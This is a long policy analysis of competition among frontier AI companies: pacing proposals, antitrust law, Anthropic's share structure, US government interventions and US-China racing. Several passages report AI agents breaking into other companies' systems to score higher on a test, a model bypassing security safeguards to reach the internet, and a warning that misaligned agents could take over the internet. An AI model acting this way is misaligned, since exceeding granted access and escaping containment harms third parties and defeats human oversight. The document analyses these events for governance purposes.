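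OpenAI had adopted the opposite kind of condition in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The revision allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than the rival.

Both conditions tie one company's precautions to another's. OpenAI's allows it to lower its standards after even one other company does so, while Anthropic's provides for raising them only after all the others agree to raise theirs. This is the clearest sign of a race to the bottom in the companies' own words. A single developer with no foreign rival would have no use for either clause, though it might find other excuses to lower its standards.

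Amodei believes that competition can also improve safety, and founded Anthropic partly on that theory. He calls it a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). A company publishes its safety methods so that others can adopt them, and its good practices attract researchers its rivals also want. When candidates accept a job, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice made the difference. After a few do, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. He acknowledges that this works best for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the field.

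Amodei is not a neutral source, and a rival may be interested in a practice without adopting it. The use of outside evaluators is a better test of whether companies copy each other's practices. In September Anthropic committed to giving an outside team lasting, employee-like access so that the team could check its training methods as well as its finished models and report incidents. Anthropic has since begun working with the team, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with embedded assessors of its own. OpenAI's decision looks like imitation, but political pressure may explain it as well as competition does, because the White House accord of late September had encouraged similar steps across the industry.

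Hadshar and Davidson also expected rivals to expose one another's failures. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems to score higher on a cybersecurity test. One of those companies was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Amodei publicly cited the incident as one of his two main reasons for slowing down. He warned that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents might be able to take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. He admitted that similar but milder incidents had occurred at Anthropic, and urged every frontier company to act as if this one had happened to it.

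Amodei publicised the incident at a rival company, but he relied on METR's independent investigation to describe the agents' behaviour. An evaluator could do such an investigation even if there were only one developer, provided the law guaranteed it access, so this episode only partly supports having several companies.

AI companies have delayed training despite competition. OpenAI paused training after the July breach, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports. In September it delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had postponed pre-training its next model from November until at least January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that both companies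 have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

Anthropic's delay is more telling because no accident forced it. The company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It has also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it improves the filters that detect misuse. At METR's latest doubling time, the length of tasks a model can do grows by a factor of about 1.3 in six weeks, so the delay is a real but modest sacrifice. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

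Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Safety and security researchers can use it during that time. Amodei recommends that everyone wait 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes Anthropic's shorter wait to pressure from investors and competitors.

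The length of the wait makes a large difference. If a company finishes a new frontier model every 90 days, a 14-day wait would keep the newest model out of capability research 16% of the time, and a 60-day wait would keep it out 67% of the time. With a 90-day wait, the company would always be doing that research with models at least one generation old. The steps Anthropic is prepared to take alone are therefore closer to a trial run than to the speed limit it wants the law to set. Amodei describes these steps as experiments, and the company can end them when it likes.

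Anthropic's shares were up about 8% early on the day of the announcement, so investors did not obviously object, though many things can affect one morning's trading.

Researchers could eventually use observations like these to test the race models. The 2016 model predicts that a leader will take more care when its lead is larger, so they could compare each company's delays with its lead at the time. So far they have three training delays to study, at two companies within five months. Two followed security failures, and outsiders do not know how large the private leads were. The episodes show that competing companies can stop for some weeks, but not that a company would keep to a slower pace for a year or more while its rivals did not slow down.

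### Proposals to slow down together

Much of the case for a single developer is that it could take its time. Several companies might gain the same advantage without merging if they all accepted the same limit on development speed. In Gan's model, a binding limit made competing companies as patient as a monopolist.

Support for coordinated pacing of AI development grew quickly in 2026. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to help build the tools for slowing development if that became necessary. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). On 4 September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws said in a statement that coordinated pacing was "likely the only" way to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026).

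On 12 September, Amodei set out a three-step plan. First, Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators whatever its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, though Amodei thought they would need the government's help to do so. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify compliance. Amodei argued that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk, because today's models are capable enough for researchers to learn from them how misalignment arises. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were not yet capable enough for this research.

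Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. According to Parekh, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also agreed, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed. Agreeing with an essay commits a company to little, and the companies did not all want the same thing. Altman welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, and said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to begin. In November he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed shared standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, which they would revise over time.

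Anthropic's filing for investors was more guarded than its chief executive's essay. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that the company would accept the evaluators even if others did not, but would pace its development only if the whole industry did. Its delay a month later went somewhat beyond that position.

The companies also stand to gain different things from a slower race. Karpf accepts that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous and calls the present race "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". But he points out that Amodei, who proposed slowing the race, was winning it, and his company was about to sell shares to the public. Amodei's proposal could preserve the leader's advantage by holding every company at its present speed, or it could make the leader wait for safety research while others caught up, depending on how lawmakers wrote it.

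In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that no one knows what pacing means or how to carry it out, so supporters can promise benefits it would not bring and opponents can attack plans nobody has made. Lifland and colleagues define pacing as controlling when AI above a specified level of capability appears within a given jurisdiction. That definition is clear enough to debate, but applying it would still require measuring capability before training finished. A waiting period is easier to check, because an inspector only needs to know when a model was ready and which researchers then used it.

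### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

American antitrust law may forbid a joint pause, the most effective kind, because it is in form an agreement between rivals not to develop or release products. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits for competition against their harms. But courts treat a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, as illegal "per se" and condemn them without considering any justification.

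The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead compares several versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which work on similar models pauses everywhere if one model fails a test for dangerous capabilities.

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk | Likely hold over rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides alone whether to pause | Little, since there is no agreement | Weak: the others may carry on |
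| Each company signs a contract with the same auditor, who triggers pauses | Moderate: one company's failed test still stops another's work | Stronger, if all of them sign |
| The companies sign a pausing agreement with one another | High: a court might hold it illegal per se | Strong, if they can verify it |
| A statute requires them to stop | Largely none, since they are obeying the law | Strong, if the government enforces it |

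The last column is an inference from each scheme's design. It rises with the legal risk through the first three rows because the features that would make a pause hold, such as firm commitments, mutual notification and penalties for cheating, are also what a plaintiff would use to prove an agreement existed.

A safety defence might not succeed under antitrust law. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition gives better results. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, where the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who weren't customers. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation, damages of three times the loss,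 and state attorneys general who need not follow federal policy.

The first lawsuit came within a week of Amodei's essay. On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They argue that the companies reached an illegal agreement, largely through their public statements on 12 September, and that slower progress would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The claim looks weak, because publicly approving of an essay is very different from making a binding pact. The suit still supports the point about deterrence, since the companies were sued before they had agreed on any actual limit.

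The harm the subscribers describe is also smaller than that of a monopoly. In the textbook market discussed earlier, a single seller hurts customers by raising the price and supplying less. Companies that slowed the training of new models could still undercut one another on the price of existing ones. Waiting longer for better models would hurt customers, but they would keep most of what competition gives them today. This argument would not apply to an agreement that also covered prices or the sale of existing models.

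The scope of any exemption therefore matters. Amodei asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", whereas Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies as seeking a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. By "moat-digging", the administration means that it suspects the companies of trying to keep out competitors. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time. Outside government, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

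A speed limit that bound only the most advanced AI companies would be an odd way to keep competitors out, because those behind would catch up. It is still reasonable to suspect that motive. Expensive tests and licences would protect the incumbents much better, because a large company can spread the cost over more customers. Rivals could also use talks about safety as cover for sharing plans on prices or products. It would be sensible for any antitrust waiver to require a government official at the talks or a published record of them.

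Congress has considered narrower measures. In July Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed an exemption for AI companies that share information about threats (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). Senators also tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). An exemption for sharing warnings would help companies learn from each other's accidents, but would not by itself let them agree to stop training.

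Regulators could act without a new law. In a March Lawfare article, Felstead proposed that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission publish guidance promising to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. Such guidance would reassure companies less than a statute, because private plaintiffs could still sue. The two agencies have since opened a joint inquiry into guidance on cooperation between competitors. Lawyers still disagree about whether any change is necessary, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a panel of contributors in November.

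A law that set the pace itself would avoid most of these difficulties, because companies that obey it are not conspiring. Amodei's November essay proposes one for companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and accept embedded evaluators. The government or licensed testers could block a release or stop internal training. Besides the waiting period, the law would set capability levels that a company could not pass without matching gains in safety.

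Such a law would give the government a strong veto over several companies without giving any of them sole control of the technology. The companies would also have a large stake in how the law defined "near the frontier". A company just below the threshold could train at full speed until it crossed it, so the leaders would want a threshold low enough to cover their pursuers, who would want a higher one. Lawmakers would have to set the threshold while relying on the same companies for much of their knowledge of what the newest models can do.

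## Who controls the AI companies: shareholders, founders and the US government

Lawmakers who want to set the pace of AI development will have to deal with a small number of people. Investors outside the US can now buy shares in Anthropic, Alphabet or Meta, much as Bostrom's open global investment (OGI) model recommends, but founders still hold most of the votes in all three. OGI also needs a host government that respects investors' property rights and still stops dangerous products. The US government intervened against AI companies several times in 2026, and these interventions are the best available evidence of how it would treat AGI Corp, the listed company in Bostrom's example.

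### Who bought Anthropic

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, and they began trading on the Nasdaq the next day. Bercea's *Anthropic IPO*, which draws on the final prospectus, reports that the company and its seven founders sold 980 million shares for $81.3 billion. At that price, Anthropic's 13.2 billion outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, and the offering made up 7.4% of them. Individual investors received less than a fifth of the offering, or under 1.5% of the company. The banks running the sale then bought another 147 million shares, which raised the portion of the company sold to 8.4%.

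*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts the stakes of two of Anthropic's business partners, Amazon and Google, at 14.6% and 13.4%, together more than three times the share sold in the public offering. Google bought some of its shares in a $26 billion private sale alongside the offering. The other buyers were Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners, and most of the seven buyers already supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity.

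Google's stake in Anthropic slightly weakens its motive to beat it in the race. In the 2016 race model, a company that receives 13.4% of its rival's prize has an enmity of 0.87 instead of 1, if the two prizes are equal. But Anthropic owns no comparable part of Google, so its motive to win is unchanged.

The partners' shares carry no general votes, but Anthropic depends on these companies for computing. It has committed to spend at least $121 billion on computing from Google, at least $110 billion on computing from Amazon, and up to $120.5 billion on computing from SpaceXAI, another direct competitor. Zinner describes contracts that govern when Anthropic can draw on its suppliers' financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent, but cautions that there is no evidence that a supplier has used these rights to pressure Anthropic. If a government made Anthropic the only AGI developer, it would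 also strengthen the companies that can withhold Anthropic's computers.

### How the votes work

In September Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve a voting majority for the founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, sets out five classes of shares. Zinner reads the final prospectus as keeping the same division of votes.

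| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total |
| N | Mainly business partners, and a Public Benefit Fund | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | No | 50.1% |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects a majority of the board |
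| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Only on certain limited matters |

The board has seven seats. The trust elects four directors, one of whom needs additional approval, and shareholders elect the other three in a general vote.

The founders have more than 50.1% of the general vote because they also own Class A shares. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder has about 240 million. Together, these shares are about an eighth of the company. Amazon, Google, the other private buyers and the Public Benefit Fund hold roughly 36% of all shares, and these carry no votes, so the founders own about a fifth of the Class A shares that can vote. That adds nearly 10% of the general vote, bringing their total to about 60%. Buyers in the public offering together have 6% or 7%.

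Bostrom's example also gives founders extra votes, but through shares that earn profits. Class F shares earn nothing, so the founders could give away almost everything they own and still control the general vote. This makes it easier for them to be generous, but it also means that people with little money at stake could one day outvote investors with a lot.

Anthropic warns in its filing that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. Nasdaq also treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", which lets it opt out of some requirements for independent directors.

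### The case for the founders and the trust

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic already gave its directors some freedom to put its mission ahead of profit. When it introduced the Long-Term Benefit Trust, Anthropic said it did not think this freedom was enough. In an ordinary company, shareholders can replace directors who use such freedom at the shareholders' expense. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023) presents the trust as the remedy because it lets people with expertise in AI and ethics choose most of the directors. These trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. Morley, Berger and Simmerman advised Anthropic as outside lawyers, so they write as advocates.

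The founders' votes are a second defence against investors. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* points out that the founders would have had only a limited voice after the IPO without them. Bostrom listed that loss of control as one reason AI companies avoid the stock market. Anthropic announced the delay to its next training run eleven days after trading began. Directors of any listed company can make such a decision, but most have to consider whether shareholders will re-elect them.

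The structure also guards against rule by one person. If most of the founders cannot agree on a vote, the Class F share follows the split among Class A shares. To decide how the Class F share votes, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, therefore needs the support of at least three of the other six founders, one of whom is his sister Daniela. Such rules would have addressed much of what Musk's co-founders at OpenAI objected to in his 2017 terms. The Class F share disappears if the company that holds it has fewer than three founders left in it for 90 days.

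Investors in companies with unequal voting rights have tended to do well. Lichtenberg cites research by the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that have gone public in the United States since 1980. Those with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The most sought-after companies are also the ones that can insist on unequal votes, so the voting structure may have had little to do with the returns. The returns also don't measure how well founders handled dangerous technology.

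### The case against them

Trustees appoint their successors by majority vote. Each term lasts one year, and trustees can renew terms without limit. The founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" in Stokel-Walker (2026), *As Anthropic Goes Public*.

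When Anthropic went public, four of its trust's five seats were filled: by the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance, not one for AI safety. That criticism is fair if the trust's main task is to judge whether a model is too dangerous, but its formal task is narrower. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy and act mainly through the directors they choose.

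It is also unclear who would stop a dangerous release. Frazier has seen no explicit rule in the prospectus requiring that such a decision go to the board. If executives decide on their own, the trust could respond only by replacing directors, who could then replace the executives. By then the model might already be in use.

The trust's majority on the board depends on its seats being filled. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), in early October 2026 the trust had three directors and one vacant seat, shareholders had elected the other three directors, and the chief executive, Amodei, could break ties. Amodei and the other two shareholder-elected directors could therefore have outvoted the trust's three.

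A more serious problem is that others may be able to abolish the trust. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could do so. Before Anthropic went public, loops found no such provision in the company's charter and inferred that it was in the trust agreement, which had not been published. Mowshowitz concludes from the October filing that the founders and employees together can now overrule the trust. If so, the trust can restrain the founders only while employees support it.

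Anthropic's employees know the technology better than outside investors do. They were due to get tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026). But many have most of their wealth in the company's shares.

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid. The board had the legal power to do this, but most of the staff threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, and investors also pressed for his return. He was back four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had voted for it lost their seats. An independent review attributed the board's decision to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about safety.

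That threat depended on competition for researchers. If the country had only one AGI developer, its staff would have nowhere comparable to go, and the board could more easily stay in place if they threatened to quit. Employees who objected to the company's wrongdoing would also have less leverage.

### What Anthropic might give away

Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares into its Public Benefit Fund. These were 6.4% of the shares outstanding at the flotation, or about 5% (Lichtenberg's figure) if one also counts all the shares Anthropic has promised to employees and others. Each founder has also pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, which together is about another 10% of the company.

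Together these come to about 2.2 billion shares, worth about $180 billion at the offer price. Dividing that among everyone in the world would give each person a single payment of $22. If the shares were instead kept as a permanent stake whose gains went equally to everyone, the Gini coefficient for Anthropic's profits would fall from Bostrom's estimate of about 0.91 to 0.76. Nobody has promised to use the money this way, and the founders can choose any causes they like. Mowshowitz expects no dividends, so the recipients would probably have to sell shares to spend anything, and would then own less of the company's later growth.

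These gifts could still help people without savings more than the public offering did. An individual in a rich country could buy one share for $83, but a farmer in Malawi is more likely to benefit from a vaccination programme that a founder funds than from access to a brokerage account.

### Ownership of the other developers

OpenAI has gone further than Anthropic by giving a specific body the power to halt a release. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation owns 26% of the shares but can appoint and remove every director. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's safety committee can stop a model's release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds.

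The committee's independence is harder to judge. By default, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board and might find it hard to ignore the potential profits. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

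OpenAI also plans to go public. In June, Axios expected it to publish its filing before Anthropic priced its shares (*Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). In the week Anthropic went public, Aprill said OpenAI still did not have to disclose much about how it is governed. A critic quoted by Fortune would not be surprised if OpenAI, finding that its structure put investors off, asked the state attorneys general to loosen the 2025 agreement. A listing would widen ownership but could weaken the OpenAI Foundation.

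Alphabet and Meta have been publicly traded for years, so anyone with a brokerage account can own part of their AI work along with their advertising. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold slightly more than half of its shareholder votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes at Meta. Elon Musk held roughly four-fifths of the votes at SpaceX before it bought xAI in February 2026.

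At four of the five companies, eleven founders control the general vote. These arrangements fit the financial half of OGI fairly well, and would fit better if OpenAI listed its shares. They fall well short of Bostrom's hope that votes as well as profits would be widely spread. Having several developers helps to spread control, since Zuckerberg has no vote at Alphabet and Musk has none in Anthropic's Class F share. If the government designated any one of the four, it would in effect be choosing one to seven people to hold the majority of the vote.

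### Foreign owners

According to Bercea, Anthropic's offering was open to the public in the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and some European Economic Area countries. People elsewhere can buy on Nasdaq if a local broker offers American shares and their government allows it. The list included no African or Latin American countries, and the countries on it already have most of the world's pension savings.

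State funds had been able to invest earlier. Singapore's GIC led a $30 billion funding round in Anthropic, and GIC's investment chief for private equity justified the purchase by citing Anthropic's lead in selling AI to businesses. Abu Dhabi's MGX joined a funding round at OpenAI in October 2024, and MGX and the Qatar Investment Authority joined one at xAI that December. Norway's oil fund owns around 1% of both Alphabet and Meta. Norwegians therefore have a small claim on two frontier developers without buying shares themselves, which is roughly what Bostrom imagined for countries with public funds.

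American law limits foreign influence more than foreign profit. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews purchases that would give a foreigner control of an American company, and the president can block them. Since 2018 it has also been able to review smaller stakes in companies with critical technology if they bring a board seat, access to technical secrets or a say in important decisions. Small purchases of ordinary shares give the buyer none of these. Bostrom suggested a fixed ceiling for each country, but the committee judges each case separately, so a foreign government cannot know in advance how large a stake would be allowed.

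A foreign fund can therefore share in an AI company's gains but has almost no say over which models the company builds or who may use them. The fund also depends on the US government not to interfere with the company or its customers.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic sought assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The government normally worries about such risks from foreign suppliers that might sabotage equipment. The Pentagon also suggested it could use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence,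 to make Anthropic lift its limits. Anthropic sued.

Anthropic's legal challenge has partly succeeded. On 27 August a federal court in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, as AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* records. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*.

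The appeals court's reasoning is a problem for the company's half of Bostrom's dual veto. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. But a company needs some influence over what its AI does to stop it from helping with a seizure of power. On the majority's view, the government may stop buying from a company because it has that influence.

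The lawsuits also moved slowly compared with AI development. Six months passed between the designation and the California ruling, long enough for the leading models to become much more capable. In a dispute over a system that could decide a war, one side might clearly have won before any judge ruled.

Still, Anthropic lost only its federal business after refusing the government. It kept its other customers and raised record sums from investors. Competition partly explains why the dispute went no further. At the end of February, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said also ruled out mass domestic surveillance. The government could buy from another company, so it had less need to force Anthropic to comply.

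If there were one designated company, its refusal of a government demand would have more effect because the government could not go to a rival. This would also give the government a much stronger motive to use the Defense Production Act or take the company over. When there are several companies, each can refuse more safely, but their refusals achieve less unless they all refuse the same demands.

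### Control over releases

The government exercised its power over releases more quickly. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not restore them until 1 July.

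OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, without such an order. Lawfare argued in October 2026, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, that the result was a licensing system in practice. One company had lost its best products for almost three weeks, so others had good reason to treat a request as more than a suggestion.

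In these episodes, the American government restrained two of the three leading companies within a short time and without a new statute. This answers the common worry that, with several developers, a government might be unable to stop them all. But both actions came at the point of release, and neither shows that the government could tell when a company was training a dangerous model or using one internally.

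Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the government used this power well. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information. Blocking a dangerous model and punishing a company for its politics could look the same from outside, and Anthropic had been quarrelling openly with the administration for months. A published standard and a quick court appeal would make the two easier to tell apart.

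Political connections gave Anthropic little protection. The trust's directors include Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, but his appointment in February 2026 did not prevent the Pentagon's designation or the June order. Anthropic also lacks the factory towns that help protect the arms manufacturers in Bostrom's comparison.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence", so the accord covers more than systems that surpass people. It is the closest US equivalent to the framework for responsible development that OGI calls for.

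According to a Reuters report of December 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the six companies voluntarily agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know exactly what the auditors must check. Each company will also pay the firm that inspects it.

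In Bostrom's example, the government pledges in return not to expropriate the company, but Reuters reports commitments only from the companies. An accord with one president also binds the next even less than a statute would, and the events of June show how far an administration can depart from a framework it calls voluntary.

### What investors and users can rely on

These actions restricted what Anthropic could sell and to whom, but the government did not take anyone's shares. Such restrictions are milder than expropriation but can still reduce a company's value. A foreign shareholder would find it hard to claim compensation for nineteen days of lost sales, because American courts rarely treat a temporary regulation as a taking of property.

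Investors were evidently willing to accept the risk, since Anthropic sold its shares above the range it had first proposed while the appeals court's ruling was still in force. But a share price is a poor measure of how safe a company is from seizure. If investors saw a 10% chance that the government would take Anthropic over and pay half its value, the price would drop by only 5%. It fell by a fifth between the first trade, at $111.50, and the next day's close, at $88.91.

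The events of 2026 have also not tested Bostrom's idea that influential domestic shareholders would defend an AGI company. The designation and the export-control order both came before the flotation, when Anthropic's owners were mostly founders, staff, funds and other technology companies. Millions of Americans may soon own small stakes in Anthropic through pension and index funds. If the government acts against the company again, their reaction will be better evidence than anything available now.

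Users abroad have less protection than shareholders. They have no property for a court to defend, and they cannot vote for the government that decides which models they may use. After the US government's order in June, they could switch from Anthropic's withdrawn models to those of OpenAI or Google, which were nearly as good. If Anthropic had been the designated company, the same order would have left its customers with older or Chinese models until the US government reversed it.

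## Rivalry between the United States and China

The US government can order an American AI company to withdraw a model, as it did in June 2026, but it cannot give the same order to a Chinese company. Any American decision about how many companies should develop AGI therefore depends partly on how China would respond. Some supporters of a single Western developer expect it to have a larger lead over China than today's companies have, which would let it slow down when AI became dangerous. Bostrom expects rival governments and their elites to have less reason to race against or sabotage the leading company if they own part of it.

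### Would a single developer be further ahead?

In a note for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson explain how faster progress in the United States could reduce racing. A merged project with all the West's AI chips might progress faster, and the further ahead the United States is, the less it risks by slowing down later.

Suppose that at today's pace American companies would reach AGI in 24 months and Chinese companies nine months later, the midpoint of Amodei's estimate of the gap. Suppose also that merging a country's projects would speed up its progress by 25%.

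| | AGI in the United States | AGI in China | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country merges its projects | 24 months | 33 months | 9 months |
| Only the United States merges | 19 months | 33 months | 14 months |
| Both merge | 19 months | 26 months | 7 months |
| Both merge, and the American project loses three months to reorganisation | 22 months | 26 months | 4 months |

The figures are invented, but any speed-up that both countries shared equally would shorten the lead, because the country with further to go would save more time.

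Hadshar and Davidson think China might well copy an American merger, and might do it faster and more efficiently. Bureaucracy could slow the American project, and having fewer teams could mean less innovation. China could also try to hold the project back, for example by blockading Taiwan to cut off its chips. It would have a stronger motive to steal the model weights, and a successful theft would reduce the American lead to the time China needed to start using them.

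Even a longer lead would help only if the United States used it to slow down. A government that merged its companies to beat China would have told voters that speed was vital, so it might find it politically harder to pause. The Manhattan Project continued after American intelligence learned that Germany was not close to a bomb. The risk that the United States would not slow down is the most serious objection, because it would remain even if the merger otherwise went perfectly.

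Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that merging the American companies would intensify racing with China. They acknowledge they could be wrong, for instance if China had too little computing power to respond. But if a shortage of chips would hold China back, the United States could restrict chips without merging its companies. Several companies under a shared limit on the pace of development could then make as much use of the American lead as one company could.

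### The case for racing and the case against

Some people want the United States to race to AGI, whether the country has one developer or several. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the strongest version of this view before criticising it. The argument is that AGI may be possible soon and could give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage. An authoritarian government could use that advantage to dominate the world permanently, so on this view the United States has to win if China is racing or soon will be.

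Supporters can add that faster progress would bring economic growth and medical cures sooner. They can also argue that slowing down would do little to improve safety, because alignment researchers need advanced models to study and to help with their work.

On this view, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign illustrative values to the four outcomes for one country, then revise them in two steps.

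| Outcome for one country | Supporters' view | After counting the risks of a race | After also doubting the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only this country races | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A race between the United States and China to build AGI could end badly in several ways. Solving alignment would deal with a misaligned AI, but it wouldn't stop a government from misusing an obedient one, or a frightened rival from starting a war to stop it from being finished. AI could also upset nuclear deterrence by helping one side locate the other's submarines and missiles. A government that feared losing its weapons in a surprise attack would keep them ready to launch at shorter notice.

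Racing would also make safety research less useful. If it doubled the speed of development, researchers would have half as long to work with each generation of models. Tests for dangerous capabilities achieve little if competition keeps the developer from stopping when a model fails.

The second revision reflects doubts that the winner could dominate everyone else. A small lead might not be enough, since military strength also depends on mass-producing weapons. A country falling behind could steal the leader's weights or, in desperation, attack its data centres.

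Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but in the last column of the table, a country still never does worse by racing. If its rival holds back, it gets 3 whether or not it races, and if its rival races, it gets 1 by racing instead of 0. The case for restraint therefore depends on influencing the rival, as they go on to argue.

Let p be the chance that China races if the United States does, and q the chance that it races if the United States holds back. With the values in the last column, racing is worth 3 − 2p to the United States and restraint is worth 3 − 3q. Restraint is better only if q is less than two-thirds of p. If China were 90% likely to race against a racing United States, American restraint would have to reduce that chance to below 60%.

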